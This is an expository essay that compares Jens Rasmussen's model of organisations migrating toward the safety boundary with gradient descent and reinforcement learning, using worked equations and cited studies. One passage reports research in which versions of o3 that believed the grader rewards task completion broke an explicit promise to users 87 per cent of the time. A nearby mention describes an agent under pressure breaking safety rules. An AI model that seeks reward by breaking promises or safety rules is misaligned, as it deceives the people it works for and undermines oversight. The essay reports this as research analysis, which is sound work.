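# Rasmussen's cost and effort gradients compared with gradient descent and reinforcement learning

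## What did Rasmussen claim, and how does a gradient-based learner learn?

Jens Rasmussen was a Danish safety scientist who studied industrial risk at Risø National Laboratory for several decades. In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), he described people at work as moving through a space of possible ways to do their job. Pressure to cut costs and the chance to save effort push them in different directions, and everyday variation also shifts how they work. He argued that the whole organisation would probably move systematically toward the limit of safe performance as a result, a process he called migration.

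Engineers who train machine-learning systems also speak of gradients and noise. Training changes a system's internal numbers in many small steps. Each step follows a gradient that a computer calculates from data, and the random choice of data adds noise. Some researchers model that noise as Brownian motion, the same image that Rasmussen used. The resemblance is hard to judge because engineers can calculate a network's gradient to eight decimal places, whereas Rasmussen gave his gradients no units. If both processes obey the same kind of equation, results about training could sharpen Rasmussen's claim about workplaces, and accident research could suggest where to look for trouble in trained systems. Neither inference is safe if the two processes share only a vocabulary.

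### Work that no instruction fully determines

Accident reviews of the time often concluded that human error was a determining factor in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. Rasmussen thought reviewers reached this conclusion too easily. The usual method of analysis breaks a job into a sequence of acts, takes the written procedure as the standard, and counts departures from it as errors. But every procedure leaves people some choice of means and timing. Its author also usually has a single task in mind, while the person doing the work has several in progress at once. He wrote that nobody follows rules to the letter in practice, which is why civil servants can strike by doing so. Even operators of nuclear plants, whose work is among the most tightly specified, modify their instructions. After an accident, an investigator will therefore nearly always find somebody who broke a formal rule by following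 established practice.

Rasmussen described how people use the freedom that rules leave them as an "adaptive search". People vary how they work and settle on ways that suit them, guided by criteria such as workload, cost, the risk of failure and the "joy of exploration". The search need not involve much deliberation. In his field studies, Rasmussen found it very difficult to isolate proper decisions. People in familiar surroundings choose among courses of action they already know, and they attend only to the information that distinguishes one from another.

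Rasmussen's main illustration is the capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise, a British passenger and vehicle ferry, off the Belgian port of Zeebrugge on 6 March 1987. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open. The British government's page on the accident, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193; the formal investigation published in September 1987 had confirmed 188 deaths.

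Rasmussen drew the accident as a tree of causes, with branches from many different offices. Some causes concern the ship's stability: equipment that a shipyard had added, the designers' stability analysis, truck companies that routinely overloaded their vehicles, and excess passenger numbers. Others concern how the ship docked and left port. Calais and Zeebrugge had different berths, operations managers had transferred the Herald to the Zeebrugge route and were pressing for time, and the crew had working patterns and rules of thumb that turned out to be unsafe. In his reading, decision makers in separate parts of the shipping company, at different times, were each trying to keep their own costs down. None of them could see the whole tree, though an analyst can assemble it afterwards. A cargo manager deciding about tomorrow's load, for example, has no reason to ask what the harbour designers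 did.

Technical protection makes the problem worse in one respect. Hazardous systems usually have several independent defences, so that a single failure does no harm. But this also means that when someone weakens one defence, nothing visible happens and that person gets no warning. Whether the shortcut was safe depends on which other defences people elsewhere have already weakened, so one person's limit of safe behaviour can shift because of what somebody in another department does. Rasmussen expected such defences to decay systematically wherever cost pressure dominates. Eventually a normal variation in somebody's behaviour sets off the accident. He argued that if an extra safety measure had blocked that trigger, another trigger would very likely have caused the accident later.

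### The space, its limits and the pushes within it

The paper's best-known diagram illustrates this argument. Rasmussen drew a region, which he labelled a space of possibilities, enclosed by three limits. Crossing the first leads to economic failure, and crossing the second makes the workload more than people will accept. He called the third the "boundary of functionally acceptable performance", or the safety boundary for short. If people cross it and cannot get back, an error or an accident may occur. A work system's position inside the region is its operating point, which can move.

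The cost gradient is management's pressure for efficiency, which pushes the operating point away from economic failure. The effort gradient pushes it away from unacceptable workload, toward ways of working that take less trouble. Rasmussen gives the two different origins, writing that management will normally "supply" the cost gradient, whereas workers have ample opportunity to "identify" the effort gradient for themselves. In the diagram, both gradients lead toward the safety boundary, so a system that yields to them moves closer to it without anyone intending that.

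The strength of the argument depends on that layout. Saving effort or money doesn't always bring an accident closer, since a better tool can make a job both easier and safer. The argument applies where the cheaper and easier ways of working generally have thinner safety margins. Rasmussen gave general reasons to expect this, chiefly that defences decay invisibly, but he did not derive it. He hedged his conclusion accordingly, writing that under "strong gradients" behaviour will "very likely" migrate toward the boundary.

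Rasmussen drew another line inside the safety boundary to show where people perceive the boundary to be. He called the strip between the two lines the error margin. An arrow pointing away from the safety boundary represents campaigns for "safety culture". He called this arrow a counter gradient, and thought such campaigns maintain the margin only while somebody keeps up the pressure.

Rasmussen's moving point represents a way of working. Surfing Complexity's *Transgressing the boundaries* (2021), a post on a blog about failures in complex systems, observes that he was modelling the people inside the system and wrote of a "work space". Readers with a background in engineering may take the point for the state of the system, but the temperature of a reactor or the list of a ship is a consequence of the way people work.

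### What he compared with a gas

The comparison with Brownian motion takes up a single sentence in the text. Conditions at work change all the time, people modify their strategies in response, and their activity therefore shows great variability. These "local, situation-induced variations", Rasmussen wrote, call to mind the "Brownian movements" of the molecules of a gas. (In strict usage Brownian motion is the jitter of a small particle that molecules strike from all sides, but the sense is clear enough.)

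The label on the diagram gives a different cause for the Brownian movements, "experiments to improve performance." Suppose a loading crew puts the trucks aboard in an unusual order because one of them arrived late. That change has no aim. If the crew instead tries the new order to find out whether it is quicker, the change is a trial, and the crew will keep the new order if it likes the result. The first kind of variation resembles the buffeting of a particle, whereas a trial is already part of the search for a gradient. Rasmussen did not separate the two. He also did not say how large the movements are or whether each is independent of the next, which are the properties that define Brownian motion in mathematics.

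He made a second comparison with physics, and he put more weight on it. Classical mechanics describes particles, their paths and their collisions, while thermodynamics can describe a field by its gradients and boundary conditions alone. An engineer can work out which way heat flows through a wall from the temperatures of its two faces, without knowing the history of any molecule. Rasmussen wanted the study of accidents to make the same change in level of description. A report that lists acts, errors and events corresponds to a description of particles and collisions. It may be accurate about one accident, but it is a poor guide to design, because the same pressures will produce the next accident along a different path. He proposed instead to identify the limits of the work space and the criteria "guiding the drift across this space".

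Rasmussen read court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence of migration under competitive pressure rather than a coincidence of independent failures. All of these cases ended in disaster, though, so they cannot show how many organisations under equal pressure stayed well inside the boundary. The research he cited on adaptation bears more directly on the mechanism. Studies of anti-lock car brakes and separate bicycle paths had found that people changed their behaviour in ways that offset the intended gain in safety, as one would expect if they move back toward a limit after somebody has shifted it. Neither kind of evidence includes a measurement of a gradient. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, notes that the diagram does not specify its variables, its units of movement or any measurable boundary. Several later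 formal versions are attempts to fill this gap.

### One step of gradient descent, by hand

In machine learning, the corresponding quantities have definitions, which a very small example can illustrate. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. The model here has one parameter, w, and predicts a quantity y by multiplying an input x by w. The data consist of two examples. In example A, x is 1 and the correct y is 2. In example B, x is 2 and the correct y is 6.

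The loss measures how wrong the model is. A common choice is half the squared error, averaged over the examples. If w starts at 1, the model predicts 1 for example A and 2 for example B. The errors are −1 and −4, the losses are 0.5 and 8, and the average loss is 4.25.

The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as w changes. For this loss it equals the error times x, which gives −1 for example A and −8 for example B, or −4.5 on average. The minus sign means that raising w would lower the loss. Gradient descent therefore moves w against the gradient, by an amount that a further number, the learning rate, controls:

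new w = old w − learning rate × gradient

With a learning rate of 0.1, the new w is 1 − 0.1 × (−4.5) = 1.45, and the average loss falls from 4.25 to about 2.48. A large neural network learns by the same rule, but it has billions of parameters, and the gradient has one component for each.

Computing the gradient over all the data before every step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses a small random batch instead. If the batch is a single example, drawing A moves w to 1.1 and drawing B moves it to 1.8. The average is 1.45, which is where the full gradient would have moved it. An SGD step is thus the full step plus a random deviation, here 0.35 up or down, that averages to zero. This combination of a systematic part and a random part is the reason for the comparison with a jostled particle.

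The deviation remains even when the model has learned all it can. The average loss is lowest at w = 2.8, where the full gradient is zero. Example A's gradient there is still +0.8 and example B's is −0.8, because no single value of w fits both. The next SGD step from w = 2.8 therefore moves w by 0.08 in one direction or the other. Later steps vary in size but keep w moving around 2.8 for as long as training continues at this learning rate.

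### Learning from reward

A model of this kind needs correct answers to learn from, but in reinforcement learning nobody supplies them. Instead, the learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Safety Testing* (2023) defines the goal as maximising the expected sum of discounted future rewards. Discounting makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward ten steps ahead counts for about a third of an immediate one. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Some methods first estimate how much reward to expect and derive the behaviour from that estimate. Others, including policy-gradient methods, adjust the parameters of the policy directly. Policy-gradient methods are the closest to Rasmussen's picture because the gradient acts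 on the behaviour itself.

Suppose that a delivery robot can take a short route or a long one and that its reward depends only on speed, 1.0 for the short route and 0.6 for the long one. A single parameter, θ, sets the probability of the short route through the formula 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 the robot takes each route half the time, and its average reward is 0.8. After each trip the policy gradient changes the parameter as follows:

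change in θ = learning rate × (reward − average reward) × s

Here s is the rate at which the logarithm of the chosen action's probability changes with θ. At θ = 0 it is +0.5 for the short route and −0.5 for the long one. If the robot takes the short route and the learning rate is 1, θ rises by 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of the short route goes from 50 to about 52.5 per cent. If the robot takes the long route instead, both factors are negative, so θ still rises by 0.1.

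Subtracting the average reward makes the two cases agree. Without that correction, the short route would have raised θ by 0.5 and the long route would have lowered it by 0.3. The mean change would still be 0.1, so the correction removes noise without altering the average change. In larger problems it removes only part of the noise, and the random choice of actions still makes the policy fluctuate.

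Repeating this update many times makes the robot almost certain to choose the short route. The calculation doesn't include the condition of the road, so if the short route crosses a frozen lake, the reward gives the robot no reason to avoid it unless falling through the ice delays it. Researchers who care about such hazards have to add them to the problem. *SafeAdapt* (2026) does this by dividing the possible states into safe and unsafe regions. In one of its test environments, a game called Frozen Lake, the unsafe states include holes in the ice. Researchers draw the boundary between these regions, and it can be part of the problem's definition without affecting the reward.

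### The comparison to test

No published work seems to equate Rasmussen's gradients with those of SGD or reinforcement learning. The closest is *Agentic Pressure* (2026), which models an AI agent under growing pressure to finish a task as its resources run down. Once the accumulated pressure exceeds a fixed penalty for unsafe conduct, breaking a safety rule gives a lower loss than keeping it. This resembles Rasmussen's idea, but it concerns an agent's behavior within a task, while the migration he describes is a change in how people habitually work. This report therefore builds its comparison from two separate literatures. The comparison has five parts, and any one could be wrong even if the others are right.

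| Part | In a work system | Candidate in a learner | What must be true for a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The current way of doing the work | The parameters, or the policy that they produce | Both positions describe behaviour, or something that fixes it |
| Force | The cost gradient and the effort gradient | The downhill direction of the loss, or the uphill direction of expected reward | The push is the slope of some definite quantity |
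| Noise | Changing local conditions, or people's own experiments | The random choice of data, and in reinforcement learning of actions | The jostling has the statistical properties of Brownian motion |
| Boundary | The limit of functionally acceptable performance | A set of unsafe states or behaviours | The limit exists independently of the loss or reward |
| Counter gradient | Safety campaigns | An added penalty that opposes the main push | The opposing push lasts as long as the pressure does |

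## Can the migration model be written as an equation?

It can, but only with the help of several assumptions that Rasmussen did not make. He gave no equation himself, but his description names four ingredients: a point that moves, pushes that have a direction, variation that called to mind Brownian movements, and a limit that people may be unable to cross back over. The simplest equation that contains all four is

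dx = v dt + √(2D) dW

The position x measures how far the operating point has moved toward the safety boundary, from 0 at the safest way of working that the organisation can sustain to L at the boundary. In *Going Solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) describe the operating point as moving continuously because its surroundings keep changing. Here, dx is its movement during a short time dt.

The drift, v, is the net push on the operating point, in distance per week. The cost gradient and the effort gradient each add a positive amount to v, and a safety campaign adds a negative amount. The operating point moves toward the boundary when v is positive and away from it when v is negative.

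The last term is the noise. W is Brownian motion in the mathematical sense, a process that starts at zero and whose changes over separate intervals are independent. Its change over a time t follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance t. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) gives share prices, thermal noise in circuits and disturbances in management systems as examples of what people model this way. The diffusion coefficient, D, sets the size of the noise. Because the variances of independent changes add up, the typical random displacement after t weeks is √(2Dt). It therefore grows with the square root of time, while the drift's contribution grows in proportion to time.

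Nobody has measured v or D for a workplace, so these numbers are only illustrative. Suppose L, the distance to the boundary, is 1, D is 0.001 and v is 0.02. In one week the drift moves the operating point by 0.02, while the noise typically moves it by about 0.045 in either direction, so in roughly one week out of three the point ends up farther from the boundary than it began. The drift and the typical noise are equal after five weeks. After a year the drift amounts to 1.04, enough to cover the whole distance by itself, and the noise to about 0.32. A manager who compared each week with the last would still see mostly noise.

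### How long the operating point takes to reach the boundary

The equation also needs a rule for each end. The process stops at x = L, an absorbing wall that represents an irreversible accident. The wall at x = 0 is reflecting, so the operating point can touch it but not pass it, because still safer ways of working would require more money or effort than the organisation can bear.

Let T(x) be the average time to reach the boundary from position x. After a short time dt, the point has used up dt and has moved to x + dx, so

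T(x) = dt + average of T(x + dx)

For a small movement, T(x + dx) is close to T(x) + T′dx + ½T″dx², where T′ is the slope of T and T″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The average of dx is v dt. The average of dx² is 2D dt, since the noise dominates over short times. Substituting both and cancelling T(x) and dt leaves

D T″ + v T′ = −1

At the boundary no time remains, so T(L) = 0. At the reflecting wall the slope is zero, T′(0) = 0. The slope that satisfies the equation and the second condition is T′(x) = −(1 − e^(−vx/D))/v, and adding it up between 0 and L gives the average time from the safest position:

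T(0) = L/v − (D/v²)(1 − e^(−vL/D))

The term L/v is the travel time at a steady speed v. When v is positive, the other term shortens this time slightly, because the reflecting wall keeps the point from wandering backward at the start. When v is zero, the formula reduces to L²/(2D). The table gives results for L = 1 at two levels of noise.

| Drift per week | Average time, D = 0.001 | Average time, D = 0.002 |
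|---|---|---|
| 0.02 toward the boundary | 47.5 weeks | 45 weeks |
| 0.01 toward the boundary | 90 weeks | 80 weeks |
| None | 500 weeks | 250 weeks |
| 0.02 away from the boundary | 1.2 billion weeks (23 million years) | 110,000 weeks (2,100 years) |

The direction of the net push matters far more here than the amount of noise. Reversing a drift of 0.02 changes the average time from less than a year to 23 million years, whereas doubling the noise barely changes the first row. But noise matters a great deal in the last row, because the point can reach the boundary only through an unlikely run of random movements. Reducing the variation in an organisation's work would therefore help protect it if it already has a net push toward safety, but would achieve almost nothing if the net push is the other way.

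Rasmussen limited his claim to "strong gradients". In the equation, a gradient is strong when vL/D is much larger than 1, and in the first row it is 20. With a drift of only 0.001, vL/D would be 1, and the average times would be about 370 weeks for a push toward the boundary and 720 weeks for a push away. Reversing such a weak push would therefore change the average time by no more than a factor of two.

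Rasmussen's remark that safety campaigns work only under continuous pressure follows from the equation. Suppose that cost and effort together push toward the boundary at 0.03 a week and a campaign pushes back at 0.05. The net drift is −0.02, and the operating point stays close to the reflecting wall, on average 0.05 away from it. If the campaign ends, the drift becomes +0.03 and the average time to the boundary falls to about 32 weeks, no matter how many years the campaign lasted. A campaign that pushes back at only 0.02 leaves a net drift of 0.01 toward the boundary, so it only delays the accident.

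The model also has a form closer to the thermodynamic description that Rasmussen preferred. Imagine a great many identical workplaces, and let p be the density of workplaces at each position. The density obeys

∂p/∂t = −v ∂p/∂x + D ∂²p/∂x²

This equation describes a field, with one condition at each wall. It gives the proportion of workplaces that will have reached the boundary by a given date, but not the path any particular workplace took.

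### What the equation had to assume

The push v is constant in this model, so people work the same way however close they are to the boundary. Rasmussen expected otherwise, and thought the most promising way to manage risk was to make the boundaries visible and give people a chance to learn to cope with them, which would make v depend on x. He also expected people to use up any extra margin designers gave them. In the equation, moving the boundary from 1 to 1.5 raises the average time from 47.5 to 72.5 weeks. If people respond by working faster or with less care, v rises and some of the 25 extra weeks are lost.

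Independent noise is a strong assumption. A crew that rearranges its work because of a broken crane may keep the new arrangement until the crane is repaired, and the effects may build up in the meantime. If each random movement repeated for four weeks before a new one replaced it, D would be four times as large over long periods. With a drift of −0.02, this would reduce the 23 million years to decades. The 23 million years is therefore the least trustworthy number in the table, because it depends on the noise having exactly the assumed statistical properties, whereas the 47.5 weeks hardly depends on the noise.

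The equation also keeps the boundary fixed at L, although Rasmussen's account of layered defences implies that it should move. A department could keep its practice steady and still end up at the boundary because the boundary had moved.

The absorbing wall also leaves out recovery. Rasmussen wrote that a system's level of safety depends on how well it can recover. He warned that a redesign that widens the normal margin may still make the system less safe if it narrows the zone in which people can regain control. An equation with a single absorbing wall has no such zone, so it cannot represent that case. The reflecting wall at the other end is just as crude, because a company that spends too much on safety may go bankrupt instead of turning back.

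Engineers already use this kind of model where they can measure both the position and the limit. *Stochastic Estimated Risk for Storage Capacity* (2019) treats the growth of stored data as Brownian motion with drift and calculates the probability that a storage system will fill up within a given period. The position is the amount of storage in use, and the limit is the total capacity. Work systems have no comparable way to measure these two quantities. Researchers also use a closely related equation, the Langevin model, to approximate SGD.

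Even with a meter, an observer would need a long time to establish the direction of the push. The best estimate of v is the total displacement divided by the time elapsed, and its standard error is √(2D/t). With the illustrative numbers, it would take about 20 weeks of records to place a drift of 0.02 two standard errors above zero, and the accident happens after 47.5 weeks on average. For a drift of 0.01, it would take 80 weeks, and the accident happens after 90 on average. Daily instead of weekly readings would not help, because the estimate depends only on the first and last positions. If workplaces do behave like this, slow migration is hard to detect from the operating point alone in time to act on it, so evidence about the pressures themselves becomes more valuable.

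### A simulation in which the limit moves

Morrison and Wears took a different approach to making the diagram quantitative, building a system-dynamics model in *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* (2022). This type of model simulates an organisation as quantities that accumulate and flows that raise or lower them. Each flow can depend on the current quantities, which creates feedback loops. Balancing loops oppose a change, as when a near miss makes people more careful, while reinforcing loops amplify it, as when people conclude from an uneventful month that they can cut a little more. The computer calculates all the flows, updates the quantities and repeats the process for the next short interval.

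In Morrison and Wears's account, the forces act on the boundary of acceptable performance, and the boundary itself drifts. This boundary is presumably the limit that people accept, since the conditions under which a ship capsizes do not change when its crew gets used to them. Pressure for better performance shifts this limit and can push the organisation toward "flirting with the margin", where the risk of catastrophic failure is very high. Their simulations reproduced the behaviour that Rasmussen and others had described in a variety of scenarios, and further runs suggested some ways to improve safety.

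The drift-diffusion equation can show why a moving limit would be dangerous. Suppose people drift towards the real boundary at 0.02 a week until they reach the limit they perceive, then drift back at the same rate. If the error margin between that limit and the real boundary is 0.4 wide, the average time to an accident is about 14,900 weeks, or nearly three centuries. At a width of 0.2 it is about 295 weeks, and at 0.1 about 69. An organisation that has used up half of a generous margin has thus lost nearly all of its protection, and on most days it would see no sign of the loss. These figures come from the equation with invented values, not from Morrison and Wears's simulation, but they illustrate the mechanism central to their model.

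The simulation keeps Rasmussen's pressures and his margin but replaces the constant push with forces that can respond to what has already happened, which makes it more realistic than the equation. It does not appear to include Brownian noise. System-dynamics models are usually deterministic, though a modeller can add random inputs, and Morrison and Wears attribute the movement of the boundary to forces. A deterministic model can explain why an organisation comes to work close to its limit, but not why one of two identical organisations has an accident in March and the other has none for a decade. Rasmussen attributed that difference to normal variation in somebody's behaviour.

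Morrison and Wears built the model from Rasmussen's description, so its agreement with him shows only that his argument is coherent, in that forces of the kind he named can produce the pattern he reported. Finding out whether real organisations contain those forces, at the necessary strength, requires measurement.

### Measuring movement toward a limit in software

Krasnovsky started from measurement, in software made of many cooperating services. When a request from one service to another fails, as sometimes happens, the first service tries again. The retry often succeeds, but it also adds work, and the system can overload if every service retries freely. Engineers therefore limit retries. Raising the limit is a good example of the changes that concerned Rasmussen, since it helps locally but uses up some of the system's shared margin against overload.

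The observer that Krasnovsky built counts first attempts and repeated attempts for two kinds of request, one to a product catalogue and one to a currency service. It divides the four counts by their total to obtain four shares. The shares must add up to one, so they cannot change independently. The observer therefore uses logarithms of ratios between them, which gives three coordinates that can vary freely. For a single service with 100 first attempts and 20 retries, retries make up 16.67 per cent of all attempts, and the operating point is the natural logarithm of 20/100, or about −1.61. On the same axis, a limit of 50 per cent lies at 0 and a limit of 20 per cent lies at about −1.39.

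The observer uses successive measurements to calculate how far the point has moved since a reference date and in which direction it last moved. It then extends that direction in a straight line in the logarithmic coordinates and outputs which limit the line would meet first and how far away that limit is.

Krasnovsky tried this on eight recorded runs of a demonstration web shop. Each run lasted a little over three minutes, divided into 19 ten-second windows. A script introduced delivery faults, the maximum number of attempts rose from two to three, and components were split, merged or replaced during the runs. The extra attempt allowed 667 requests to succeed after failing twice.

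Two of the runs reached the same point for the catalogue, with 100 first attempts and 20 retries under a limit of 50 per cent. The retry share had just fallen to that level in one run and had just risen to it in the other. A dashboard that displayed only the current share and the limit would have shown the same values for both. Krasnovsky then lowered both limits to 20 per cent for the second run without altering the measurements, and the distance to the first limit along the projected line shrank from 1.394 to 0.193. The equation's fixed wall excludes this case, in which the boundary moves closer to a system whose own behaviour stays the same.

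Much of the practical benefit came from careful bookkeeping rather than the geometry. When a component splits in two, its old counter no longer covers the same work. An observer that ignored such changes gave 80 correct assessments out of 362 and made 48 wrong decisions about whether a service was within its limit. Two observers that tracked the changes each gave 304 correct assessments and made no wrong decisions, and one of them used plain percentages. The logarithm of the ratio of retries to first attempts also identified the same direction and first limit as the full set of coordinates.

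A separate experiment gave the logarithmic coordinates more of an advantage. Krasnovsky gradually shifted processor time among 11 components and compared how soon two alarms detected the shifts, one using raw shares and the other log-ratios. Both detected all 250 shifts. The log-ratio alarm was earlier in 207 of them, tied in 40 and later in three, with an average lead of about 50 seconds. In the undisturbed runs, it raised nine false alarms and the raw-share alarm raised six. With a stricter threshold that made the false alarms equal, it still led by about 39 seconds. Krasnovsky does not claim that the coordinates alone explain the lead, because the two alarms also differed in their calibration and in how they estimated normal variation.

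This work comes closest to giving Rasmussen's diagram measurable axes, but it leaves out the forces that drive migration. Krasnovsky states that the observer does not measure organisational pressures. In the eight runs, a script produced the faults and the experimenter set the number of attempts, so nobody was responding to a cost or effort gradient, and the results cannot show whether software teams migrate. The limits are also administrative, and Krasnovsky has not yet established that crossing one leads to a failure of the service. It is therefore safer to read them as a rule about retries than as Rasmussen's boundary of functionally acceptable performance.

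The observer also has no Brownian noise term. It can smooth its recent measurements to reduce the influence of random fluctuations, but it doesn't model their size or assume anything about whether each is independent of the next. For the same reason, it reports how far the software is from the limit but not when it will get there. Krasnovsky notes that a forecast in time would need a model of how quickly and how persistently the software follows its current direction. In the drift-diffusion equation, v is the speed, and the size of v relative to D determines how long a direction must persist before it can be distinguished from the noise. In principle, one could estimate v and D from a long enough series of these measurements and then check whether the noise is Brownian, but three minutes of scripted faults would not provide enough data.

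## What moves, and is it pushed by a gradient in the same sense?

The drift-diffusion equation has a single moving point, x, whereas Rasmussen's 1997 paper describes the varied activities of many people. Cook and Rasmussen reduced these activities to one operating point when they applied the 1997 model to hospitals in 2005.

A single point that averages several crews can hide how close one of them is to the safety boundary. Suppose two loading crews both work at 0.4 on a scale where the boundary is at 1. If one crew instead works at 0 and the other at 0.8, the average is still 0.4, but the faster crew's margin has fallen from 0.6 to 0.2.

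A single operating point describes an organisation best when its parts are tightly coupled, which is also when the point moves most. Cook and Rasmussen describe a surgical patient who could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient there was waiting for an intensive-care bed, whose occupant was waiting for a ward bed, whose occupant was waiting for a relative to drive him home. Units that normally absorb each other's delays had begun to behave as one system. Cook and Rasmussen represented this as a sudden increase in the size of the operating point's movements, and averaging is one explanation. If 16 units each shift by about 0.08 in a week, their average typically shifts by 0.02 when they move independently, but by 0.08 when they all move together.

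*Theory of collective learning in populations of adaptive agents* (2026) describes a population of learners by how common each possible policy is, rather than as a single point. Policies that earn more than the current average spread, and the others become rarer. This description is closer than a single point to Rasmussen's text and to the field he preferred over particles and paths.

### What could move in a learner

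An optimizer, the program that carries out training, changes a model's parameters, so the parameters are literally what moves. But they are a poor match for a way of working, because different parameters can produce identical behaviour. For example, a model that multiplies its input by a and then by b doubles every input if a is 1 and b is 2, and also if a is 0.1 and b is 20. For a small step of gradient descent, the change in the product ab is proportional to a² + b², which is 5 for the first pair and about 400 for the second. The same training example would therefore change the second model's behaviour about 80 times as much as the first's, even though the two models behaved identically before the step.

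The policy is a better match, because it describes behaviour directly and so is the counterpart of an established practice.

An agent's conduct within one run corresponds to a crew's conduct on one sailing, and *Agentic Pressure* models movement of this kind. The agent may change its behaviour as the run goes on, but its parameters usually stay fixed, so those changes don't last. The LessWrong post *two notions of a goal* points out that training and acting are separate processes in a model whose training has ended, whereas continual learners such as people do both at once. A crew that tries a shortcut is doing its job and changing its habits at the same time. Migration, a lasting change of practice, therefore corresponds to the movement of a policy during training.

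### The worker and the optimizer

When workers find the effort gradient, the same person notices that a shortcut is easier, takes it and saves the effort. Training separates these roles. The optimizer computes the gradient and changes the parameters, while the model need not contain information about the loss or the reward. The delivery robot's θ rose after every trip, but nothing in the robot's choice of route referred to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model can reliably earn high reward without having an internal concept of it. Rasmussen's cost gradient is closer to training in this respect, since a crew can work to a tighter timetable without knowing how the timetable affects the company's accounts.

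Some language models, however, do represent the grader, the automated process that scores their outputs. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, while the other's reversed the two preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task in which it had to choose between keeping an explicit promise and completing the work.

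A late version of o3 broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. A model that followed the leadership's wishes would have shown the opposite pattern. The figures for an earlier version were 40 and 24 per cent. Across 14 programming tests, the grader's supposed preference in coding style also became more influential on average during training, though the increase varied between tests. *Physics of RL* suggests a possible reason, based on a toy mathematical model: more varied training favours reasoning about reward, because such reasoning is useful in every task.

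The late version of o3 thus resembles Rasmussen's worker more than the delivery robot does, because beliefs about what earns reward affect o3's behaviour. But those beliefs are about which action the grader will score highest, not how the loss changes with billions of parameters. The optimizer still has to compute that slope during training.

Workers and optimizers also differ in how much of the system they take into account. In Rasmussen's account of the Herald, the decision makers each cut their own costs, and the safe limit for one depended on what the others had done. Training usually scores the whole model with one number. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) writes the general problem as finding the parameters that minimise the sum of a measure of performance on the data and a weighted penalty that favours simpler or more robust solutions. Each component of the gradient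 is the slope of that sum with respect to one parameter, so its calculation takes account of the current values of all the others. The cargo manager could not take account of the other decisions in this way.

A group of learners, each with its own loss, is closer to the shipping company. *Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) explains that their simultaneous descent amounts to descent on a single function if that function's slope in each learner's own parameters equals the slope of that learner's loss. Departments that all reduce the same company-wide total would meet this condition, but departments with separate budgets might not.

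Suppose, for example, that inspectors become stricter when they see a crew hurrying, and that strict inspections slow the crew down. The inspectors then relax, and the haste returns. Let h be the crew's haste and s the strictness of the inspections, both relative to normal. If h changes at the rate −s and s at the rate h, the point (h, s) moves in a circle. Each group always responds in the way that suits it, but a path that runs downhill all the way can't return to its starting point, so the two groups are not descending any common function.

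### When a set of pushes is a gradient

A field of pushes assigns a direction and a strength to every position. It is a gradient field if the slope of a single function gives the push everywhere. With two coordinates and smooth pushes, the push along the first axis must change with the second coordinate at the same rate as the push along the second axis changes with the first. For the crew and the inspectors these rates are −1 and +1, so their field is not a gradient field.

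In one dimension, every continuous push is the slope of some function, so the question of whether the push is a gradient did not arise for the drift-diffusion equation. Rasmussen's diagram has two dimensions, where a push need not be the slope of any function. If his cost and effort gradients are constant, their sum is the slope of a tilted plane. If they vary from place to place, or if departments respond to one another, nothing in his account guarantees that their sum is the slope of a single function.

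Plain gradient descent follows a gradient by construction, because the optimizer starts from a loss and computes its slope. But Maier and colleagues describe how a recommendation system can change what its users like, and so change the data it learns from next. The optimizer then descends a loss surface that changes along with the model.

Reinforcement learning does not always follow a gradient. When later rewards count for less, the true policy gradient applies the discount twice. It discounts the rewards that follow a choice, and it multiplies the contribution of a choice made at step t by γ^t, where γ is the discount factor. Many programs leave out the γ^t factor. Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

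Their proof uses an agent that makes at most two choices. It must choose correctly at the first step to reach the second, and correctly again to earn a reward of 1. Two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, set the probabilities p₁ and p₂ of the correct choices through the formula that the delivery robot used. The average update is

F₁ = γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂

F₂ = p₁ p₂(1 − p₂)

F₁ changes with θ₂ at the rate γ p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂), while F₂ changes with θ₁ at the same rate without the factor γ. The two rates are equal only if γ is 1. If γ is 0.9 and both probabilities are one half, the rates are 0.05625 and 0.0625.

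This failure is mild in practice, because both pushes still point toward the correct choices and the agent improves. The update is the gradient of the undiscounted reward with one component scaled down by γ, and measuring θ₁ in different units would make it a gradient again.

Nota and Thomas also built an example with much worse consequences. A single parameter controls the agent's choices, and an agent that always chooses well earns 99 points, while one that always chooses badly loses 99. The discount factor is 0, so the usual update depends only on the immediate reward of each choice. The good action earns 2 points more than the bad one at the first step and 4 points less at the second, but a large later reward more than makes up the difference. A correct gradient for this discount factor would count only the first step and favour the good action. The usual update gives both steps full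 weight, so it favours the bad action and leads the agent toward the worst possible policy. Because there is only one parameter, the update is still the slope of a function, but not one that anybody would want to maximise.

A discount factor of 0 is extreme, so the example shows what can happen rather than what usually does. However, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the update for the gradient of the discounted reward. Nota and Thomas reviewed the papers behind eight popular algorithms and found only one that acknowledged leaving out the factor.

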